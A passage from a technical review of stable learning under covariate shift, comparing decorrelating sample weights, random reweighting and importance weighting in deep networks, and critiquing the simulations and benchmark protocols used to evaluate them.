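The independence weights give the same mean squared error in every row. That error is lower than unweighted training's when the share is below 65% and higher when it is above. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do worse than standard ones when the test data resemble the training data. The method in the last column needs test inputs. These would let the developer use V wherever it helps, with a negative coefficient in the bottom row. Ordinary validation would again favour the unweighted model.

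### Decorrelated Weighting Regression

Joint densities are hard to estimate when there are many features. The algorithm of Kuang and colleagues, Decorrelated Weighting Regression or DWR, instead searches directly for weights W_1, …, W_n that remove the correlations between features. Its decorrelation loss is the sum of the squared weighted covariances,

L_B(W) = Σ_{j≠k} [ (1/n) Σ_i W_i x_ij x_ik − ((1/n) Σ_i W_i x_ij) ((1/n) Σ_i W_i x_ik) ]².

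In the example with two binary features, now coded as −1 and 1, let cases where the features agree have weight a and cases where they disagree have weight b. The covariance is zero if 0.8a = 0.2b, and the weights average 1 if 0.8a + 0.2b = 1. The solution is a = 0.625 and b = 2.5, as before.

This agreement reflects a general result, Lemma 1 in the paper. For a fixed number of features, some set of weights brings the loss to zero as the sample grows. One such set is the product of the estimated marginal densities divided by the estimated joint density.

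Other sets of weights also make the features independent. In the same example, the developer could give a weight of 1.31 to cases where both features are 1, 0.19 where both are −1, and 2 where they differ. Each feature is then 1 in 72% of the weighted data instead of 50%, and the effective sample size is slightly higher, at 67%. To choose among the solutions, Kuang and colleagues penalise the variance of the weights, and they prove that a strong enough penalty leaves only one solution. With this penalty, some correlation between the features may remain.

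The full algorithm chooses the weights and the regression coefficients β together:

min_{W, β} Σ_i W_i (y_i − x_i β)²

subject to

- L_B(W) < λ₂, which limits the remaining correlation
- Σ_j |β_j| < λ₁, which limits the size of the coefficients
- (1/n) Σ_i W_i² < λ₃, which keeps the effective sample size above roughly n/λ₃
- ((1/n) Σ_i W_i − 1)² < λ₄ and W_i ≥ 0, which stop the weights from all shrinking to zero or becoming negative.

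The algorithm starts with equal weights and zero coefficients. It then alternates gradient steps on the weights and the coefficients, holding the other set fixed each time, until the objective stops changing. Each round takes time proportional to np². Because the weights multiply the squared errors, the weight step also favours cases that the current model fits well. DWR's weights can therefore depend on the outcomes, unlike a density ratio.

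A more serious weakness is that the decorrelation loss measures dependence between only two features at a time. In the example with S₁, S₂ and V, every pair is already independent, so the loss is zero with equal weights and minimizing it need not remove the false coefficient of 0.6. Kuang and colleagues suggest adding polynomial functions of the features to the loss. Adding S₁S₂ would work here, but an analyst who had thought of that term could also have put it in the model. SRDO does not have this problem if its classifier is flexible enough, because shuffling removes all dependence among the features at once.

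Shen and colleagues describe what decorrelation gains and costs. They assume that the omitted term is never larger than δ. With unlimited data, the least-squares coefficients can then be wrong by up to 2δ/γ + δ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. For two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, γ² is 1 − ρ, so 1/γ grows tenfold as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.99. A small misspecification can therefore cause a large error when features are nearly copies of each other. With weights and a finite sample, the error is of the order of

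δ/γ_w + σ √(E_train[w²]/n) / γ_w,

where γ_w is the value of γ after weighting and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Decorrelation brings γ_w closer to 1, which reduces the first term, but it also raises E_train[w²] in the second. Whether it pays depends on the sample size.

### What ideal weights select

Xu and colleagues interpret these methods as feature selection, in which the developer keeps the features with non-zero coefficients. The features worth keeping are what they call the minimal stable variable set, the smallest set S for which

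E_train[Y | S] = E_train[Y | X].

Under covariate shift, the same equality holds in the test distribution, so these features are enough to predict the average outcome there. If the model is flexible and the data unlimited, any set that contains them is also enough, including the set of all features. Xu and colleagues prefer the smallest set because relations between features often change.

The minimal set is unique if the training density is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of feature values can occur. If a feature in the set had an exact copy, either could be used, so there would be two minimal sets. The definition concerns only the average of Y, so it leaves out any feature that affects only the spread of Y.

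Their main theorem covers weights that depend only on X and make the features exactly independent with mean zero. With such weights and unlimited data, weighted least squares gives a coefficient of zero to every feature outside the minimal set S. Let V be such a feature and E_w the average over the weighted distribution. Since the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the coefficient of V is E_w[VY]/E_w[V²]. The weights leave the average outcome given X unchanged, and that average depends only on S, so we can write it as f(S), where f may be nonlinear. Because V is independent of S and has mean zero, the numerator is E_w[V f(S)] = E_w[V] E_w[f(S)] = 0.

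The guarantee for features inside the set is weaker, because each has a non-zero coefficient under some ideal weights but may not under others. For example, suppose that y = x² and x is spread evenly over [−1, 1]. With equal weights the best-fitting line is flat, so the procedure discards the only feature that matters. Asymmetric weights could give the line a slope, but the independence condition does not require them. Xu and colleagues say such failures are very rare. A coefficient of exactly zero requires some symmetry, but with noisy data the procedure can also discard a feature whose coefficient is only small.

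They also bound the error for a finite sample of size n and imperfect weights. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n but grows with the largest weight. The other depends on the mean squared error of the weights, so more data reduces it only by improving the weights. The error in the weights is harder to keep small for DWR than for SRDO, because DWR removes only linear correlation.

### Where the approach fails

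Independence weights do not correct every covariate shift. With a single feature, the product of the marginals is the training density, so all the weights equal 1 and the parabola's fitted line stays at 2x − 2/3 for both buyers. With more features, the weights can keep the linear model from using an unstable feature as a stand-in for an omitted term. But the model still omits that term, so its best coefficients for the stable features can change if those features are distributed differently in the test data.

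The theorem also does not cover changes in Y given X. In the coloured-digit task, colour helps to predict the label even when the shape is known, so it belongs to the minimal stable set of the training data. A model trained with ideal weights therefore still uses colour, so it fails when colour's relation to the label reverses.

An unrecorded cause creates the same problem. If one hospital sends most patients with an unrecorded risk factor to the same ward, the ward helps to predict the outcome, so the model keeps a coefficient for it that is wrong at a hospital that assigns patients differently.

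Some artificial targets also contain impossible cases. If a data set records sex and pregnancy, a target population in which the two are independent includes pregnant men. The training data contain no such cases to reweight, so overlap fails.

Even when every combination is possible, a large number of features can make the weights unusable. Suppose there are ten separate pairs of binary features like the pair in the first example. The weights multiply, and the effective sample size falls to 0.64¹⁰, or about 1.2%, so 1,000 cases are worth about 12. Continuous features can be worse. For two normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the weights that keep both marginals have a second moment of

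(1 − ρ²) / √(1 − 4ρ²).

This is 1.4 when ρ is 0.4 but infinite once ρ reaches 0.5, a common correlation in real data. An independent target with narrower marginals can keep it finite, so it helps to be able to choose among decorrelating weights.

### Removing fewer correlations

Much of this cost may be unnecessary. Correlations among stable features do no harm to the selection, but DWR and SRDO remove them too. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, propose a method, SVI, that tries to leave them alone. It alternates between computing weights and selecting features. The selection step gives each feature j a probability μ_j of being stable, and the next weighting step multiplies the covariance of features i and j by

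A_ij = 1 − μ_i μ_j.

If two features both have a probability of 0.9, the factor is 0.19, so the algorithm puts little weight on decorrelating them. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the factor is 0.91. At the end, the developer keeps the features whose probability is above a threshold and fits a new model to them.

The selection step penalizes the number of features, which is meant to remove unstable features that keep small coefficients because the weights are imperfect. Yu, Cui and colleagues support this with a theorem about the lasso, a regression method that sets small coefficients to zero. If the stable features are uncorrelated, have variance 1 and all have positive coefficients, the theorem requires the sum of an unstable feature's correlations with them to be less than 1 in absolute value. An unstable feature with a correlation of 0.6 with each of two stable features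 does not meet this condition, but it does if the weights reduce both correlations to 0.4, so the features need not be completely independent. However, the theorem assumes that the omitted nonlinear term is uncorrelated with the linear part of the model, so it does not cover the case where V stands in for S₁S₂. The evidence that the alternating procedure converges is also only empirical.

SVI needs the outcomes to compute its weights, and its rounds have to run one after another. In *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler remedy: running a weighting algorithm from several random starting points and averaging the weights. Averaging makes the weights less extreme and reduces the error that comes from the random start, but it cannot remove an error that all the runs share.

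However, averaging valid sets of weights does not always give a valid set. In the binary example, the weights 1.31, 0.19 and 2 make the features independent, and so does the set that swaps the first two. Their average, 0.75 for agreeing cases and 2 for disagreeing ones, leaves a correlation of 0.2. Yu, Li and colleagues therefore prove their result for a stricter version of DWR, which also requires each feature's weighted mean to be zero. The valid weights then form a convex set, so any average of them is also valid. If a solution exists, there are infinitely many once n exceeds p(p + 1)/2 + 1, which is 56 for ten features.

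A developer can also decorrelate one feature at a time. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) do this while training random forests and neural networks in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*. At each split of a decision tree, every candidate feature gets its own case weights, which make it independent of the other features. The developer sets a minimum effective sample size, and the method spreads the largest weights over the other cases until it reaches that minimum. They mainly want to find out which features matter, and they report that stronger decorrelation makes this easier but reduces predictive accuracy on data like the training data.

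### Features that a network learns

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) decorrelates the features that a neural network computes from an image, rather than columns in a table. In one illustration, most training images of dogs show them in water, and an ordinary network relies on both the dog and the water. The paper's method, StableNet, is meant to make the network rely mostly on the dog.

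Learned features can depend on each other in complicated ways. A feature and its square, for instance, can be uncorrelated although one determines the other. StableNet therefore passes each feature through several random cosine functions,

h(z) = √2 cos(ωz + φ),

where ω comes from a standard normal distribution and φ is uniform between 0 and 2π. It then chooses weights that make the covariances between one feature's cosines and another's as small as possible. Five functions per feature are enough in practice, according to the paper. Training alternates between updating the network with the current weights and updating the weights for the new features.

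A network trains on only a small batch of images at a time, too few to measure dependence between features across the whole data set. StableNet keeps a running summary of earlier features and sample weights, adds it to each batch, and adjusts only the weights of the current batch. The trained network makes predictions without sample weights. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) also combines random cosines with sample weights to handle distribution shift, as part of a method for removing data from deep models.

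The theory of Xu and colleagues offers StableNet limited support. It concerns fixed features that are either stable or unstable. A network's features change during training, and a single feature can respond to both dogs and water. Making that feature independent of the others does not separate its response to dogs from its response to water. StableNet also compares features in pairs, so it would miss the dependence in the example with S₁, S₂ and V.

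### Many artificial targets

A developer can generate many target distributions instead of choosing one, and look for relations that hold in all of them. In *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting*, He, Shen and colleagues (2023) draw random weights that depend only on x. Each set of weights turns the training data into a simulated environment with a different distribution of inputs but the same distribution of Y given X. The method then applies an IRM-like penalty that favours features whose coefficients stay the same across environments. It draws new weights at every training step so that the model cannot rely on a relation that holds by chance in a few environments.

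In the example with S₁, S₂ and V, random weights change how often V equals S₁S₂. If V equals S₁S₂ in 80%, 50% or 20% of the weighted data, the fitted coefficient of V is 0.6, 0 or −0.6, respectively, while the coefficients of S₁ and S₂ can stay at 1. The penalty would therefore discourage the model from using V. As with IRM under covariate shift, a model that included S₁S₂ would not need the penalty.

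He and colleagues prove, for one stable and one unstable feature, that the unstable feature's coefficient varies more across environments than the stable feature's. They assume that the weights leave the features' variances and correlation unchanged, and that E[V g(S)] varies more across environments than E[S g(S)]. Given the first assumption, the second is equivalent to the conclusion. The theorem therefore gives a condition under which the method works, but little reason to expect that a particular data set meets it.

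Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, replace random weights with weights that depend on the model's own prediction g(x). They assume that the outcome is a causal function g₀(X) plus noise that is independent of g₀(X). The expected squared error of g₀ is then the same for high and low predictions, so giving more weight to either does not change its average error. Their method penalises models that lack this property. With R = (Y − g(X))², the penalty is

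T(g) = ∫ (E[R · 1{g(X) ≤ s}] − E[R] P(g(X) ≤ s))² dP_g(s),

where 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and P_g is the distribution of the predictions. It checks, for each threshold s, whether cases with predictions up to s have the same average error as all cases.

This criterion can detect the false coefficient that pairwise decorrelation misses. The squared error of S₁ + S₂ + 0.6V is 0.16 for some predictions and 2.56 for others, while that of S₁ + S₂ is always 1. (Their theory assumes predictions with a continuous distribution, so the example is only an illustration.)

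Yang and colleagues add the penalty to the ordinary loss and show that the sum corresponds to a regularised worst-case loss over reweightings that depend on the prediction. The method resembles distributionally robust optimisation, but the developer does not have to specify the set of shifts separately. Hidden common causes do not invalidate this guarantee. Finding g₀ is harder, because other functions can also have a constant error, so the proof needs a further condition to exclude them. The penalty can also increase the loss of the correct model if the assumption about the noise fails. For example, if costs vary more among severely ill patients than among mildly ill ones, even the correct cost model has larger errors at high predictions and is penalised for them.

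## Controlled experiments with the test distribution supplied or withheld

The theory behind importance weights, independence weights and random weights mostly assumes unlimited data or ideal weights. Researchers can test how these methods perform on samples of ordinary size by creating the shift themselves. They then know both distributions and can decide whether to give each method the test inputs.

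### Linear models with test inputs supplied

Wen and colleagues check whether weighting could help by comparing the worst-case loss of the unweighted model with that of a model trained against an adversary that reweights the data. They first tried this check on synthetic data, fitting a straight line to 500 points with inputs spread evenly between −1.5 and 2. When the true relation was the line x + 1 plus a little noise, the two losses were nearly equal, however narrow the regions to which the adversary could shift weight. When it was the cubic x³ − x + 1, the losses differed clearly even for moderately narrow regions.

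They then ran the check on ten real data sets: eight classification problems from a public repository, the fuel consumption of 392 cars (Auto-mpg), and the survival times of 1,523 cancer patients. The gap was statistically significant only for Auto-mpg and a data set on liver disorders when they used linear models, and for none of the ten when they used more flexible kernel models.

They needed shifted test sets to check whether weighting helped in those two cases. Auto-mpg already had a shift because its data come from three cities, so they trained on the first city and tested on the second or third. They split the cancer patients unevenly by sex or by stage. In the split by stage, the training set received 80% of the stage-4 patients and 20% of the others. For the classification problems, they had the adversary weight a quarter of the data and used mostly the cases with large weights as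 the test set.

Wen and colleagues then gave the test inputs to four weighting methods, including KLIEP and a relative density-ratio method. These methods had a lower test loss than unweighted training on the liver data and Auto-mpg. On the other eight data sets, they did not reduce the loss significantly and sometimes increased it, which Wen and colleagues attributed to noise. A developer without the test inputs would therefore have been little or no worse off on those eight, even though the inputs had shifted.

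The check's success is less impressive than it looks. Wen and colleagues chose an adversary of medium strength because a weak one finds no problem in any data set and a strong one finds a problem in all of them. A developer who doesn't know the likely shifts can't tune the adversary this way. The same kind of adversary also produced the test sets for the classification problems, so the agreement between the check and the test on the liver data is unsurprising. Auto-mpg is better evidence because its shift was not made to match the check.

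### Why weights fade in deep networks

A straight line can't fit a curve everywhere, and the importance weights determine where it fits best. A large neural network can often fit every training example, so there may be no such trade-off. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) tested whether the weights still matter in that case.

They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings gave about the same share as no weighting at all. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Among models that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed. (The first figure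 uses majority votes over nine starting points, which removes some of the randomness.)

The weights still made little difference when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels at random, and the network could fit all of the flipped labels too. They flipped the labels to address the possible objection that weighting had not changed the ideal classifier, since an image of a cat shows a cat whatever its weight.

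They weighted by class, whereas a density ratio depends on the input. But the explanation that Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give for the fading covers any positive weights within fixed limits. Common classification losses fall roughly exponentially with the margin m, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. A weight w then only shifts the margin by a constant:

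w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

Once the model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up its parameters. As the margins grow without limit, the constant log w matters less and less.

For example, suppose there are two training examples, a positive one at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1, and the model predicts the sign of ax + b. If the positive example has a weight of 256, the loss is

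256 e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−(a − b)).

For a given a, the best b is ½ log 256, or about 2.8, so the boundary between the two classes is at x = −2.8/a. When a is 3, the boundary is at −0.92, very close to the negative example. When a is 30, it is at −0.09, and it approaches the midpoint as a grows.

The midpoint is the boundary with the largest margin, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. In general, this boundary depends only on where the examples are. Xu, Ye and Ruan proved that when a straight boundary can separate the data, weighted training of a linear model converges to the largest-margin boundary whatever the weights, which affect only the speed. Their bound on the remaining distance is proportional to 1/log t after t training steps, so squaring the number of steps halves the bound. If no straight boundary separates the data, the weights do affect the final model, which fits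 the familiar results for misspecified models.

Margins do not grow without bound under squared loss, but *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) found that the weights do not affect the final model there either. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples, the gradient of the squared error on an example is a multiple of that example's input vector. Each training step therefore adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights change only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one parameter setting that training can reach this way fits all the examples, so every weighting that brings the training loss to zero leads to that setting.

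Zhai and colleagues illustrated this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits. Unweighted training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved that the predictions of weighted and unweighted neural networks become arbitrarily close as the networks get wider. This holds even if the example weights change during training, as in group DRO, provided that they converge to positive values.

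The argument does not depend on how the weights were computed, so it applies to independence weights as well as density ratios if the model ends up fitting every training example. A developer who trains such a model may gain little from test inputs used only to compute weights, and would do no better with independence weights.

### What restores the effect of weights

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Developers who adapt BERT, a language model, to a new task typically train it for three or four passes through the data, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiment the effect of the more extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights can therefore still matter in ordinary practice, but how much they matter depends on when training stops, which has no obvious connection with the shift.

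In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect of weighting because it keeps the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also stayed sensitive to the weighting, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

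According to Zhai and colleagues, the L2 penalty has to be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. They proved that if a wide network's average training loss still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted, unpenalised model by at most order √ε. In the experiment with six digits, all three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 10 made the parameters differ but kept the training loss from reaching zero.

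Removing training examples changes a network's predictions more than giving them small weights does. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This fits the theory, which assumes that every weight is above zero. Removing an example is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, and it can change which boundary has the largest margin.

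Another option, which Zhai and colleagues point to, is a loss that falls like a power of the margin *m*, such as 1/*m*, when the margin is large. A weight then rescales the margin instead of shifting it by a constant, so its effect does not fade as the margin grows. In the two-point example with a weight of 256 and the loss 1/*m*, the best boundary is at *x* = −15/17, or about −0.88, however large *a* becomes.

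These theorems cover linear models and very wide networks trained to convergence, so they do not show how quickly the effect of importance weights fades in a particular network.

### Exact weights compared with TILT

Weighting can also perform poorly when the model is too simple to fit the true function everywhere. Yamamoto and Wainwright compared their method, TILT, with weights calculated from the true densities, so the weights contained no error from estimating the density ratio. In one experiment, they fitted a cubic polynomial to a curve with a local wiggle that no cubic can follow. They drew 320 labelled training examples and 320 test inputs, and gradually shifted the distribution of the training inputs from the test distribution towards its mirror image.

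Weighting by the exact ratio of test to training density got worse as the shift grew, because the weights vary too much. At the largest shift, the training and test densities are proportional to x⁴(1 − x) and x(1 − x)⁴, so the ratio is ((1 − x)/x)³, which has an infinite second moment under the training distribution. Weighting by the exact relative ratio, which is bounded, did better than the exact ratio from about halfway through the range of shifts. TILT had the lowest error of the three throughout.

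Yamamoto and Wainwright chose the curve so that unweighted training would extrapolate badly, and left unweighted training off the plot because its errors were too large for the scale. The experiment therefore shows that test inputs are valuable when the model is wrong in the region where the test data lie, but not how often this happens.

In another experiment, a small image classifier was trained on clean photographs and tested on darker, blurrier versions. TILT outperformed unweighted training once the shift was moderate, but with no shift, one of its two versions did slightly worse. The comparison did not include importance weighting. TILT also had an advantage because labelled test images were used to choose the strength of its penalty. The gain is hard to explain by reweighting alone, because the distributions of clean and heavily blurred photographs hardly overlap.

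### The simulations of Kuang and colleagues

Researchers who study agnostic shift withhold the test inputs from every method. Kuang and colleagues created their environments by selecting cases from a common pool. In their main simulation, half the features are stable and half unstable, and the two groups are independent in the pool. The outcome is

Y = Sβ_S + S₁S₂S₃ + noise,

and the fitted models are linear, so they omit the product. Let f(S) be the outcome without the noise and V one of the unstable features. The simulation keeps each case with probability

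|r|^(−5D), where D = |f(S) − sign(r) V|.

The bias rate r sets the strength and direction of the correlation between V and the outcome. If r is 1.7, a case where V equals f(S) is always kept. The probability of keeping a case falls to 27% if V and f(S) differ by 0.5 and to 7% if they differ by 1. If r is −1.7, cases where V is close to −f(S) are more likely to be kept. Selection does not depend on the noise, so this is pure covariate shift.

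Each method was trained in one environment with a positive r and tested in environments with r between −3 and 3, excluding values from −1 to 1. The table gives the results for 2,000 training cases. The average error is the mean of the root mean squared error (RMSE) across test environments, and the stability error is the standard deviation of the RMSE across those environments.

| Number of features | Training r | Average error, ordinary regression | Average error, DWR | Stability error, ordinary regression | Stability error, DWR |
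|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.486 | 0.476 | 0.058 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.514 | 0.473 | 0.090 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.568 | 0.476 | 0.144 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.523 | 0.480 | 0.116 | 0.014 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 0.532 | 0.490 | 0.138 | 0.073 |

DWR's main benefit is that its error varies much less between environments. With ten features and a training r of 1.7, its stability error is 87% lower than ordinary regression's, but its average error is only 8% lower. Ordinary regression gets worse as the training bias grows, while DWR's error hardly changes.

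Much of this benefit is gone with 40 features, where DWR has to remove 780 pairwise correlations using 2,000 cases. The total error in the coefficients of the unstable features falls only from 0.661 to 0.606, while with ten features and the same r it falls from 0.243 to 0.052. The 40-feature setting also has four misleading features instead of one, because the simulation biases a tenth of the features.

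When the test r is above 1.3, DWR does worse than ordinary regression because V is still a useful proxy for the missing product. DWR does better in environments where the correlation has reversed, so the average error depends on how many environments of each kind the researchers include. If they had tested only on strongly positive values of r, ordinary regression would have had the lower average error.

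### Decorrelation in other simulations

Xu and colleagues tested decorrelation as a feature selection method, which is how their theory treats it. They used a similar simulation with 10,000 training cases, five stable features and five unstable ones, but made the selection of cases much stricter. At r = 2.5, a case has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being kept if one of the two biased features differs from f(S) by 1 and the other matches it. Each method picked five features, and a neural network then learned to predict the outcome from them.

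DWR and SRDO selected the stable features more reliably than eight other selection methods, including the lasso and random forests, and also had the lowest errors in the test environments. DWR performed well when the outcome contained a product of three features. When the outcome contained a small random neural network instead, DWR failed if training bias was high, while SRDO did much better. This is expected, because DWR removes only linear correlations.

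Xu and colleagues also varied the number of features that the final network received, and it did best with exactly the five stable ones. Although overlap holds in theory, it almost fails in practice because the strict selection leaves very few cases where the biased features disagree with f(S). The network learns little about these cases even from 10,000 examples, whereas a flexible model with unlimited data would learn to ignore the unstable features.

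He et al. got much less favourable results for decorrelation when they tested random weighting. They had only 1,000 training cases, the unstable features depended on the stable ones even before selection, and the missing term was a random neural network. The table shows mean squared errors for two of their settings. The random weighting results are for the version with the IRM-like penalty, and DRO is trained to perform well on the worst distribution near the training data.

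| Method | Average error, 10 features | Worst environment, 10 features | Average error, 20 features | Worst environment, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted training | 0.577 | 1.153 | 0.546 | 1.045 |
| DWR | 0.517 | 0.920 | 0.591 | 1.133 |
| SRDO | 0.594 | 1.193 | 0.547 | 1.046 |
| DRO | 0.506 | 0.916 | 0.554 | 1.032 |
| Random weighting | 0.423 | 0.591 | 0.500 | 0.865 |

(The settings also differ in their selection rules, so the columns do not isolate the effect of more features.)

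SRDO, which did best in most of the simulations of Xu and colleagues, is no better than unweighted training here. DWR helps in the first setting but hurts in the second. According to He and colleagues, these failures occur because good weights are hard to compute from a limited sample, especially with many features. That is plausible, because they had a tenth as many cases as Xu and colleagues, but the two simulations differ in too many ways to be sure.

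Random weighting does best in most settings, although its lead over other methods that create artificial environments is sometimes small or absent. In a setting with a stronger nonlinear term, clustering the training inputs and treating each cluster as an environment gave an average error of 0.525, against 0.534 for random weighting. With 30 features, a method that infers environments from the training data did as well as random weighting on average. The gain may therefore come more from requiring a relation that holds across several reweighted versions of the data than from the randomness of the weights.

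### The comparison with test-aimed weights

Kuang and colleagues compared DWR with ordinary regression, the lasso, ridge regression and a variant of the lasso that avoids selecting correlated features together. The last three penalise large coefficients, and all three did slightly worse than ordinary regression. None of the four uses test inputs, so the experiment adds no evidence for the claim that domain adaptation cannot address agnostic shift. That claim rests on the information domain adaptation needs. The baselines of Xu and colleagues and of He and colleagues don't use test inputs either.

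It would be unfair to give one method test inputs and then present the result as a contest between equals. But such a method would be a useful benchmark, since it would show how much of the loss from not having test inputs DWR recovers. In a simulation, the exact density ratio is even available. For one biased feature, a training bias rate of r and a test bias rate of r′, it is proportional to

|r′|^(−5|f(S) − sign(r′) V|) / |r|^(−5|f(S) − sign(r) V|).

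With 2,000 cases, these exact weights might do worse than DWR even in the environment for which they were made, because extreme ratios between weights leave a small effective sample. If r is 1.7 and r′ is −1.7, for example, a case with f(S) = 1 and V = −1 gets about 40,000 times the weight of a case with f(S) = V = 1.

A different experiment would test the claim about unknown environments more directly by computing the weights for one test environment and scoring the model in another. In the earlier example with S₁, S₂ and V, a model weighted for an environment where V equals S₁S₂ in 20% of cases would have a mean squared error of 2.08 in an environment where V equals S₁S₂ in 80% of cases. With independence weights, the error there would be 1.

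The comparison also lacks a richer model as a baseline, which would need no test inputs. The noise in the simulation of Kuang and colleagues has a standard deviation of 0.3. With 2,000 cases and ten features, an ordinary regression that included S₁S₂S₃ would have an error close to 0.3 in every environment, compared with 0.473 for DWR. An analyst would not know which product to add, but could try a model flexible enough to fit it. DWR's advantage over ordinary regression therefore applies to an analyst who is committed to a linear model.

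### What the designer of a simulation decides

In all three sets of simulations, the researchers chose which features were stable, recorded all of them, and kept the distribution of Y given X fixed. Decorrelation depends on these assumptions. The results show that the methods can work when the assumptions hold, and roughly how much data the methods need, but are not evidence that the assumptions hold for hospital records.

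The designer also decides how the unstable correlations change. Both Kuang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested on environments with positive and negative bias rates, so a feature that correlates strongly with the outcome in training often has the opposite correlation in test. This kind of change does the most harm to a model that uses the feature. If a correlation only weakens from one hospital to the next, as many do, unweighted training may still perform better than weighted training.

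Xu and colleagues also set each selection method to pick five features, the true number of stable ones. An analyst with real data wouldn't know this number and would have to choose it without labelled cases from the test environments, and ordinary validation would tend to favour keeping the unstable features.

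## Tests on real data from places and times not seen in training

Besides running simulations, Kuang and colleagues tested DWR on one real problem, predicting air pollution from the weather in ten US states. The outcome was the concentration of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. The features were air temperature, humidity, pressure, wind speed and wind direction. Each state counted as an environment.

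Kuang and colleagues trained every model on State 1, chose its settings using data from States 1 to 4, and tested it on all ten states. They measured each state's distance from State 1 by adding up the absolute differences between the two states' average features. DWR had larger errors than the ordinary methods in states close to State 1, but the gap closed as the distance grew, and DWR had smaller errors in the most distant states. Its error also varied the least between states. They attribute its larger errors in similar states to variance, since reweighting moves the training data away from a distribution that already resembled the test data.

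One would expect this pattern if decorrelation works, but the evidence is weakened by the distance measure, which compares only averages. Two states with the same average temperature and humidity would be at distance zero even if temperature and humidity were positively correlated in one state and negatively in the other, which is the kind of shift DWR is designed for. The data also probably leave out some stable features. Traffic, industry and dust affect PM10 and differ between states, so the same weather can occur with different pollution levels.

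The choice of settings is a bigger problem. Kuang and colleagues say they have in mind a researcher with a single data set, but they tuned with measured PM10 levels from three other states, so only six of the ten test states were new. The extra states probably mattered. DWR gives up some accuracy on data like the training data, so tuning on State 1 alone would have tended to favour little decorrelation. DWR also had more to gain from tuning than the lasso, which has one setting. DWR has four, and trying five values of each, as Kuang and colleagues describe, gives 625 combinations. A researcher with outcomes from four states could instead train on all four, but the study does not include that baseline.

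### Choosing settings without the test environment

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied this problem for image classifiers in 2020. They argue that choosing a model's settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, so a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the settings. They compared three such rules.

| Rule for choosing settings | Data it uses | What it assumes |
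|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | Held-out examples from all the training environments, pooled | The test environment resembles the training environments |
| Leave one environment out | Each training environment in turn, scored by a model trained on the others | Training and test environments come from one larger population of environments |
| Test-environment validation | Held-out examples from the test environment, with labels | Nothing about the shift, but it needs the data that are supposed to be unseen |

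Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the third rule a valid way to run a benchmark, but they still report results under it, limiting each algorithm to 20 evaluations on the test environment. In the air-quality study, Kuang and colleagues mixed the first rule with the third. With the same data, they could have used the second rule on States 1 to 4 and reported results only for the other six states.

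The testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image data sets, each from several environments. PACS, for example, has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes of object. A model trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine algorithms, including group DRO and IRM, with 20 random choices of settings each. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total. No specialised algorithm had a clear advantage over carefully tuned unweighted training, which also beat the best results they found in earlier papers.

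| Data set | Best earlier result, average accuracy | Unweighted training in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST (digits at six angles) | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS (four styles) | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home (four styles, 65 classes) | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The results in the table are not directly comparable, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a 50-layer network for the last three data sets, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used an 18-layer one. The larger network and careful training more than made up for the missing algorithm, which suggests that some earlier papers credited their algorithms with gains that had other causes.

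The theory gives a reason to expect this result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all their data sets except the coloured digits, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they should be labelled. This is covariate shift, under which IRM with a flexible enough model finds the same predictor as unweighted training.

### Test data that leak into a benchmark

A benchmark can leak information about the test environment even if no algorithm trains on data from that environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured two such leaks.

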